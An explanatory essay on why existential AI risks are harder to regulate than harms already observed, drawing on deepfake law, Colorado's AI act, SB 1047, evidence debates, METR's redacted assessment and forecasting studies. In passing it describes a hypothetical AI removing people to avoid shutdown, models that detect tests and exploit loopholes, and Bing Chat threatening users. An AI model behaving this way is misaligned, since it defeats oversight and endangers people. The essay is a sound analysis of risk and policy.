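# Why existential risks from AI are harder to regulate than harms already observed

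## What separates an existential risk from a harm that regulators already know?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener to present-day philosophers and computer scientists. Legislatures took it up much later, with tools developed for a different kind of problem. Most safety law responds to injuries that have already happened. After a boiler bursts or a medicine harms patients, investigators work out why, and lawmakers write a rule against whatever went wrong.

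### Harm, risk and catastrophe

An observed harm has already happened to identifiable people, and somebody can count it and trace it to a cause. A risk is a harm that may yet happen, though the word has at least four meanings, which Kasirzadeh distinguishes: the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. The last meaning suits regulators because it produces a number. In Kasirzadeh's example, a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. This calculation requires both figures. For an event without precedent, the data are scarce or unreliable, as Kasirzadeh notes, so the figures are largely a matter of judgement.

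Risks can also be ranked by severity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, uses three levels. Local risks affect particular people or communities. Catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Existential risks are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. The chapter does not apply the one-tenth figure strictly. Its examples of catastrophe include a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system, yet only China and India have enough people to meet the threshold alone. Recovery is a better dividing line, so a catastrophic risk is better defined as a risk of very large harm from which people could recover, whatever the exact toll. Legislatures set their own thresholds when they write the term into statutes.

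The definition of existential risk also covers outcomes in which everyone survives but people permanently lose the ability to change how they live or who rules them.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. Its standard illustration is a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, has the sole goal of making paperclips. The system removes people because they might switch it off, and takes everything within reach to use as material. Each gain in resources makes the next one easier, and because modern economies connect almost everything to everything else, the system soon reaches every sector.

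Kasirzadeh defends the accumulative hypothesis, in which the damage starts with many AI systems, none of which has to be superintelligent. Each harms a different part of society, and the harms then worsen one another in specific ways. For instance, surveillance erodes trust in government, and a distrustful public is easier to manipulate. As this continues, society becomes less able to correct itself. Eventually some event triggers a permanent collapse of the weakened system, though that event alone does not explain the collapse.

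Kasirzadeh illustrates the mechanism with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated close to 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, household devices have become entry points for criminals, and governments of all kinds watch their citizens. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who trust nobody riot, and states fight each other when they might have helped one another. A sturdier society might have survived the same blackout, with heavy losses, and rebuilt.

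Critics can reply that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which quickly spread from one region to become a global emergency. The pandemic showed how fast damage can spread, but the world also recovered, so the example doesn't show that recovery would fail, which is the point in dispute. Critics can also object that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh concedes that the necessary monitoring still needs significant development, and leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. This is a serious gap for regulators, who would need those thresholds to judge when harms that are tolerable individually have become intolerable together.

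The accumulative view also makes existential risk harder to distinguish from ordinary harm. If it is right, some of the harms that agencies already handle one by one are early stages of an existential catastrophe, and an agency that handles them well reduces existential risk even if it never addresses that risk explicitly.

### How an observed harm becomes a rule

Regulation of an observed harm tends to run in a loop: an incident, a search for its cause, a rule aimed at that cause, measurement of how well the rule works, and correction where it fails. US federal law has gone through most of this loop for intimate deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images made of someone without their consent.

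On 2 October 2023 in Aledo, Texas, Elliston Berry, then 14, woke to frantic texts from a friend. Somebody had used AI to make ordinary photos of Berry and two friends look like nudes. Within a day, according to The Texas Tribune (2025), edited photos of nine girls were going round the school. The AI Incident Database, a public log, lists seven girls. It also reproduces an Austin American-Statesman report, *Sen. Ted Cruz, Texas high schooler urge US House* (2024), which attributes the incident to a male classmate who used an AI tool and Snapchat. The sources differ, but the number of victims can be checked. The wider trend has also been measured. CBS News' *Teen victim of AI-generated "deepfake pornography" urges Congress* reported more than 21,000 deepfake pornographic videos online in one year, up more than 460% on the year before.

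Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, campaigned for a federal law. She testified that Snapchat took eight and a half months to remove the images, and did so only after Senator Ted Cruz's office stepped in (Senate Commerce Committee, *Revenge Porn Victims, Experts Share Powerful Testimony During Hearing in Dallas*).

President Trump signed the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) on 19 May 2025. Under the act, a person who knowingly publishes a real or AI-made intimate image of someone faces up to two years in prison, or up to three if the victim is a minor, subject to conditions on matters such as consent and intent. These penalties applied immediately, while platforms that host users' content had one year to set up a process for removal requests. Platforms must now take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The act closely fits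 the Aledo case because it covers both the classmate's conduct and Snapchat's duty to remove the images.

Measurement began a year later, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the removal duty, opened a website on 19 May 2026 where victims can report platforms that ignore requests or have no process for them (FTC, 2026). In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed people to that site once the 48-hour removal deadline has passed. Each complaint names a platform and a missed deadline, which gives the regulator unusually clear data.

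Enforcement followed quickly. On 20 May the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools that they appeared to lack a removal process and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The Justice Department believes that James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026, is the first person convicted under the Act. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he was sentenced to 15 years. Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, so his sentence is weak evidence of what the Act does alone.

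Efforts to correct the harm have begun and are already disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) identifies a possible drafting gap. The Act's criminal provisions cover "digital forgeries" separately, while its removal duty mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A court might conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes at all, although the overlapping definitions also support the opposite reading. Minnesota has banned the tools themselves, known as "nudification" technology, and xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, challenged the ban in court in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the tools but considers the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. These disputes are about drafting and free speech, and the parties agree on the harm and its source.

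### Where the loop breaks

Existential risks have six features that interfere with this process, each mainly at one step.

- Long delay breaks the search for a cause. In Aledo the images spread within a day. When damage builds for years across many companies, systems and governments, an investigator has no classmate to find.
- The lack of a track record removes the incident. No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, so there is no first case to investigate and no series from which to calculate a rate. Regulators then face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late.
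- Poor understanding, among experts as well as the public, breaks the step from cause to rule. Congress could write a 48-hour deadline because everybody knows what removing a picture involves. Whether the danger lies in one superintelligent system or in many ordinary ones is still in dispute, and the answer changes the rule. Kasirzadeh would meet decisive risk with central controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and accumulative risk with a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data.
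- Uncertain severity leaves the rule without a scale. Lawmakers fit penalties and compliance costs to the size of the harm. If the plausible outcomes run from a bad week to extinction, the same testing duty can look negligent to one legislator and absurd to another.
- Uncertain duration breaks measurement. A total needs a closing date. Engineers can say when a blackout ended, but nobody can yet say when, or whether, a regime with no visible challenger will fall.
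- Irreversibility breaks correction. Grey and Segerie argue that existential risks demand prevention because "learning from failure becomes impossible by definition".

An existential catastrophe is, by definition, permanent, irreversible and as severe as anything could be, and no amount of research will make it reversible. But a regulator does not know whether a particular hazard would ever go that far, and so cannot be sure of facing an existential risk at all. Delay, track record and understanding, by contrast, depend partly on what people have observed so far, and smaller incidents or better monitoring could improve all three.

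### Two cases: infrastructure and entrenchment

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, payments, hospitals and communications. Attackers can use AI to automate attacks on them. Grey and Segerie class an attack that cripples a nation's infrastructure as a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, because people would repair the damage. To become existential, the outage would have to spread across continents, and hospitals, markets and communications would have to fail before engineers restored power. Governments would also have to lose the ability to help one another, perhaps because they were at war, and the survivors would have to permanently fail to rebuild. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes most of these stages. The last is the hardest to believe, and Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse without recovery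 is possible but extremely unlikely.

Entrenchment means that a regime gains the means to stay in power whatever its population wants. AI could contribute by watching people at a scale no human police force could manage. Grey and Segerie again separate catastrophic from existential risks by whether recovery is possible. AI surveillance that supports authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people is catastrophic, while a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove is existential. One entrenched dictatorship among free countries is a disaster for its people, but it does not take away the future of humanity as a whole. To become an existential risk, a regime would have to go through at least three more steps. It would have to close off every internal route to its removal, including revolt, coups, defection by its own officials and the death of its leader. It would also have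 to become safe from outside pressure, either by dominating other states or because similar regimes had taken hold everywhere. Finally, that condition would have to last indefinitely.

### Observed harms that the law reaches late

Governments do not always act promptly on harms they can see, as even the deepfake example shows. According to the Congressional Research Service, state laws on intimate images preceded the federal law by 12 years. The 48-hour duty took effect more than two years and seven months after the morning in Aledo. The problem grew during the year that platforms had to prepare. The Record reports that enforcement began six months after Grok started posting millions of nudified images of people, including children.

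Algorithmic discrimination is a harder test. It occurs when automated systems treat people worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Grey and Segerie list bias in hiring and lending among the kinds of harm in the AI Incident Database, which holds over 1,000 cases of actual or narrowly avoided harm. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. The law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the statute as the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI. Organisations that used such systems would have had to run risk-management programmes, assess impacts and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

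None of those duties took effect. The legislature delayed them from 1 February to 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the state's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the firm Lowenstein Sandler. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sets out what the state's new act requires from 1 January 2027. Developers must document their systems' intended uses and known limitations. Companies must notify people when an automated system will materially influence a decision about matters such as a job, a loan or housing. If the decision goes against a person, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person may ask for a human to reconsider. Only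 the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The privacy group EPIC objects that legislators dropped the duty of care and the risk-management programmes, which would have applied before a bad decision harmed anyone.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for even this narrower version to be delayed until at least 12 months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office had kept the January date in its October draft but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the date in *A view from DC*. More than two years after Colorado first legislated, no company there has yet had to comply with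 either version.

The six features explain little of this. The harm is on record, a refused applicant feels it at once, and an employer can often reverse a refusal. Only the cause is hard to find, because applicants see their own rejection but not the pattern across thousands of others, which is a reason to value the new duty to explain. Litigation and resistance from business explain much of the rest. An observed harm gives regulators evidence, but somebody still has to want the rule and win the argument for it.

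The difference between observed harm and existential risk is therefore one of degree, and a hazard can have some of the features without the others. Climate change involves long delays and uncertain severity, but scientists can measure its progress every year. Nuclear war would involve hardly any delay, and physicists understand the weapons well, but there has never been a full-scale exchange to learn from. The two AI cases also differ in which features they have. An attack on a power grid is an incident with a date, but investigators may never identify who was behind it. Everyone may know who is responsible for an entrenched regime, but there is no single day on which removing it became impossible.

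## How much evidence should a regulator have before acting?

Regulators who want to prevent a first catastrophe have to act on weaker evidence than a record of harm, and they disagree about how much weaker it can be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science for governments, that the evidence dilemma arises because AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

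David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of the regulator's problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it cheaply, but they do not know what it will do. By the time they know, whole industries depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. An early British royal commission worried most about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads, because people could already see that problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) makes a similar point about the internet, where early technical choices persisted even as risks emerged. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised governments to prefer decisions they could later correct.

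That advice only partly applies to existential risk. In Collingridge's version, a society that learns of a harm late can still correct it, though with more difficulty. But once a regime has closed off every route to its removal, people have excellent evidence that it is entrenched and no power to act on that evidence.

Waiting does not guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models reliably before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Tests could therefore miss a dangerous capability however long a regulator waits for the results.

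### The case for a high standard

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated developers of the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to switch off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

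In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he faulted the bill for ignoring how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had just signed to address "specific, known risks", and with state agencies' ongoing analyses of AI threats to California's critical infrastructure.

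Newsom also objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. A small, specialised model might escape the rules even if it was just as dangerous, while a large model doing trivial work would face strict ones. Stronger evidence of danger would not resolve this objection. His demand for empirical evidence is harder to assess, because he did not say what finding would have satisfied him, and opponents of a rule can keep raising a standard that nobody has specified.

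In an open letter to Newsom, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, rejected any implication that it lacked a basis in empirical evidence. He added in a California State Senate press release that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks while making promises that nobody could enforce.

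Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and 16 co-authors made the academic case in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) for "a high evidentiary standard" where policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. They argued that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risk it was meant to address. Bommasani and a slightly larger group developed the argument in the journal *Science* in 2025, urging governments to speed up the production of evidence through testing before release, disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. They also wanted regulators to look at marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools. For an attack on a power grid, the relevant evidence would be how much further an attacker gets with a model than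 with a search engine and ordinary hacking software.

A regulator can require strong evidence without requiring observed harm. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, counts theory and simulation as rigorous evidence if the methods are transparent, replicable and sound. The California report, which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, makes the same argument, with the example that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists could make that prediction because they had a well-tested theory of fission. Researchers have no comparable theory of how a model's capabilities would lead to the collapse of a society, so the example supports prediction in general more than any particular prediction about AI.

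The California report also records how much the evidence changed in the nine months after the veto. OpenAI rated its risk levels as medium for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, meaning that a version within the next few months might cut the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten. People who wanted more evidence in September 2024 had some by June 2025, although much of it was companies' assessments of their own products.

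Somebody still has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, experts nominated by governments and organisations work towards reasoned agreement and use standard terms for any remaining uncertainty. Bommasani found no established process of this kind for AI. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy*, which introduces the *Science* article, says consensus will be difficult because AI researchers disagree about core issues. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI. Until such a body can deliver a consensus, a legislature that requires one before acting has in practice decided to wait.

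### Ignorance as a reason to regulate

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply to both the veto and the 2024 statement. They accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the existing evidence is a skewed sample of what matters, so a regulator who relies on it alone will systematically neglect some risks.

The evidence is skewed partly because companies choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, but the company never published a report on the incidents. The evidence also overrepresents harms that are easy to measure. Researchers can readily spot a model's openly hostile statements about a group and train the model not to make them, but it may still describe different groups in subtly different terms. Past success can also mislead, because a system can work for a long time before it fails. Casper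 and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986. But engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights, so the case is a better argument for reporting near misses than for distrusting experience.

These points show that a lack of evidence is weak proof of safety, but not that any particular neglected risk is real. Casper and colleagues also focus on biases that would hide danger, such as industry funding of research, although a company can profit from exaggerating how powerful its product is.

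They argue that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and they illustrate this with three unlabelled quotations: a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the Lofgren letter. The three sound alike, but sincere and paid sceptics ask for more evidence in much the same words, so the resemblance is weak evidence of who is right. By 1965 epidemiologists had already linked smoking to lung cancer in large studies, and nobody has equivalent data on AI catastrophes. The history is more useful as a warning that companies may know about risks they haven't disclosed. Oil companies had documented climate risks internally, and in the California report Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this that outsiders should verify what companies claim. They do not suggest that AI companies share the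 oil companies' motives.

Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 statement for leaving out the industry affiliations of five of its authors. The 2025 article in *Science* lists such ties.

In the most practical part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that the less a government understands, the more it needs process rules that make developers produce information.

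They propose 15 objectives of this kind, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports, and whistleblower protection. In their comparison of seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15. The United Kingdom and the United States each met one, by having a government AI institute.

Read this way, the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group wants governments to generate evidence, and Casper and colleagues would accept delay for some substantive rules. They still differ over how much a government may require while the evidence is thin. The distinction between process and substantive rules also doesn't settle every case. In SB 1047, the duty to submit a safety plan was a process rule. The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down is harder to classify, because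 it governs how they build and run the system but also restricts which systems they can offer. Casper and colleagues ask only that developers document whether they have shutdown procedures.

Process rules are also more burdensome than their defenders tend to admit. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the societal dangers of AI. That is plausible for registration, which requires little work. But an independent assessment requires staff, time and access to confidential systems, which is a heavier burden for a small developer than for a large one. They point out that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, which answers the objection for those companies but not for a new competitor. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small firms, but it would involve the crude targeting that Newsom disliked.

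A less visible drawback of reporting requirements is false reassurance. If models can recognise a test, a company may accurately report misleading results, and a regulator may relax when it should not. Detailed reports can also help rivals or attackers, so Casper and colleagues would give full documents to the authorities and redacted ones to the public. Developers may also write less down if they expect a court to read it. Casper and colleagues reply that companies already have this incentive, and that only a legal duty to document dangers will overcome it.

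These drawbacks don't defeat the case for rules that produce evidence, but they do limit what such rules can achieve against an existential risk. Reporting a danger does not stop it, so a government that learns of one through a filing still needs the authority to intervene and enough time to do so.

### What US courts have required of agencies

American courts have faced this question for decades, usually when a company challenges an agency's rule. Two decisions show how much the answer depends on the wording of the statute.

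In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's order to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the agency control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The companies wanted proof of actual harm, which was hard to provide because people also absorb lead from food, water and paint. A divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that danger means a threat of harm. Under a precautionary statute, he held, an agency may draw conclusions from imperfect data and theoretical projections, but not from wild guesses. He also reasoned that a smaller chance of harm could justify a rule if the harm would be greater.

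The Supreme Court was stricter in the *Benzene* case (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia and nobody had identified a safe level, so the agency set the lowest limit it considered feasible. The Court struck the rule down without a majority opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, wrote that the agency first had to show that existing exposure more likely than not posed a "significant risk". He said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but a reasonable person might well see a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes as significant.

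Under Stevens's test, the agency only has to show that the risk is large enough to matter, not that harm is more likely than not. It may make cautious assumptions and need not wait for deaths. When OSHA issued the same one-part limit again in 1987, it included numerical estimates of the risk, calculated from studies of exposed workers. An AI regulator has no comparable data on people exposed to smaller versions of an existential catastrophe. Under a statute that courts read as they read OSHA's, a court could strike down an AI rule for that reason. A statute worded like the Clean Air Act would let the agency act on a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe. But if the imagined harm is large enough, this sliding scale seems to justify action at almost any probability. Wright's bar on guesswork is the main protection against that.

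Neither decision requires a legislature to prove a significant risk before it passes a law. Newsom's demand for evidence was a political judgement, and California could have enacted SB 1047 without meeting the *Benzene* test. Legislators can also choose the standard of evidence an agency must meet. Their wording has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

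### Evidence that companies hold

Even a regulator with a clear legal standard may lack access to the facts. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, which affects how long governments have to resolve the evidence dilemma. METR said Anthropic supplied training metrics, computing figures, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026, where RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

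METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. The evidence from unreleased models mattered because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

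Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Readers therefore cannot check that analysis, even though any forecast of continued acceleration depends on assumptions about such bottlenecks.

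The company's stated reason was that the confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers". This deserves some weight, since publishing the details of faster research could spread the acceleration that METR was investigating. But withholding them also benefits a company with competitors. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, described the material as commercially sensitive in a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but refused to give the committee the unredacted report.

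Full access to a company's evidence would not settle how much risk its models pose. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, also relied substantially on private evidence from internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and summarised the results.

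Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied to White on the same day. He accepted the case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that it did not prevent confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee, and asked for the full report by 11 December. Anthropic had given METR access voluntarily, and Byrne was asking for another voluntary disclosure. Casper and colleagues propose that a regulator should receive the unredacted documents by law.

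## Can anyone say how likely or how severe these risks are?

Even a regulator who could read every company's files would have to judge how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Published estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the usual ways of settling such disagreements work badly for these risks.

### Three grounds for a probability

Forecasters can support a probability with the frequency of similar past events, a tested model of what causes the event, or their own record of good judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

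Motor insurers can estimate risk well from past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a slightly different group might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these indicates how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or to lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every event is unique to some degree, but they consider extinction caused by AI far more so than the political upheavals that forecasters usually tackle.

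Attacks on infrastructure and the entrenchment of authoritarian rule have more precedents in their early stages. Intruders break into computer networks often enough for analysts to collect statistics, and many democracies have become dictatorships. But no cyberattack has caused an irreparable collapse, and no regime has yet proved impossible to remove, so there are no records of the existential stage.

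Researchers can sometimes estimate the risk of an event that has never been recorded by modelling its causes. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that destroyed civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Researchers can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable model for AI. Some forecasters assume that a system as capable as a person would need about as many computations as a human brain, and use that to estimate when such a system might arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and the assumption is no help in predicting whether people would keep control of the system.

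A forecaster's track record is a poor guide to how well they predict very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of everything they forecast. F always reports it. G does the same, but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Under a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, F's average advantage is on the order of 0.0001. Chance variation in the scores is far larger, so it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

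The calculation shows that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal whether they are rightly putting a risk at one in a million or wrongly putting it at 1%. Larger errors are easier to catch. If someone gives each of 20 unrelated events a 20% chance and none happens, they have probably been overestimating, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 1% of the time. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way because nobody has 20 comparable events to forecast.

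### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions, and most of the rest were specialists in particular risks. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

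The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. However, someone who sincerely believes that the danger will arrive late would be expected to forecast the same way, so the pattern does not establish bias.

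By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups predicted AI progress poorly. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

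Over all 38 questions, which included energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Predicting a test score also requires different knowledge from predicting how governments and companies would react to a dangerous system. The forecasting scores therefore don't establish that the experts are also right about extinction, but they do weaken the sceptical argument that generalists with good records deserve more trust than AI specialists who may be caught up in their subject.

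### Why the two camps disagree

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for the source of the gap. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, and found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement. The gap therefore doesn't measure how divided experts are in general, though the reasons for it are informative.

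The sceptics and the concerned group both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they disagreed about how long AI would then take to become far more capable than people in every respect, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

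Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one of the twenty percentage points. A legislature that waits a few years for forecasters to agree may therefore find that they still disagree, unless events are more dramatic than those the questions covered.

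### What 272 experts estimated

Most forecasting studies treat AI as one risk, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) divides it into 24. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

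Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no further measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

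Under business as usual, experts on average estimated a 21% chance of catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and weapons, and an 18% chance from the centralisation of power. With mitigations, these estimates fell to 12% and 11%. Experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more under business as usual, and none below 5% even with mitigations.

There are reasons to discount these high numbers. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of expert belief rather than real-world frequencies. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer a long survey about its dangers. Of the 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 took part. The apparent benefit of mitigation is also uncertain, because the scenario specified no policies and each expert could imagine a different set of policies.

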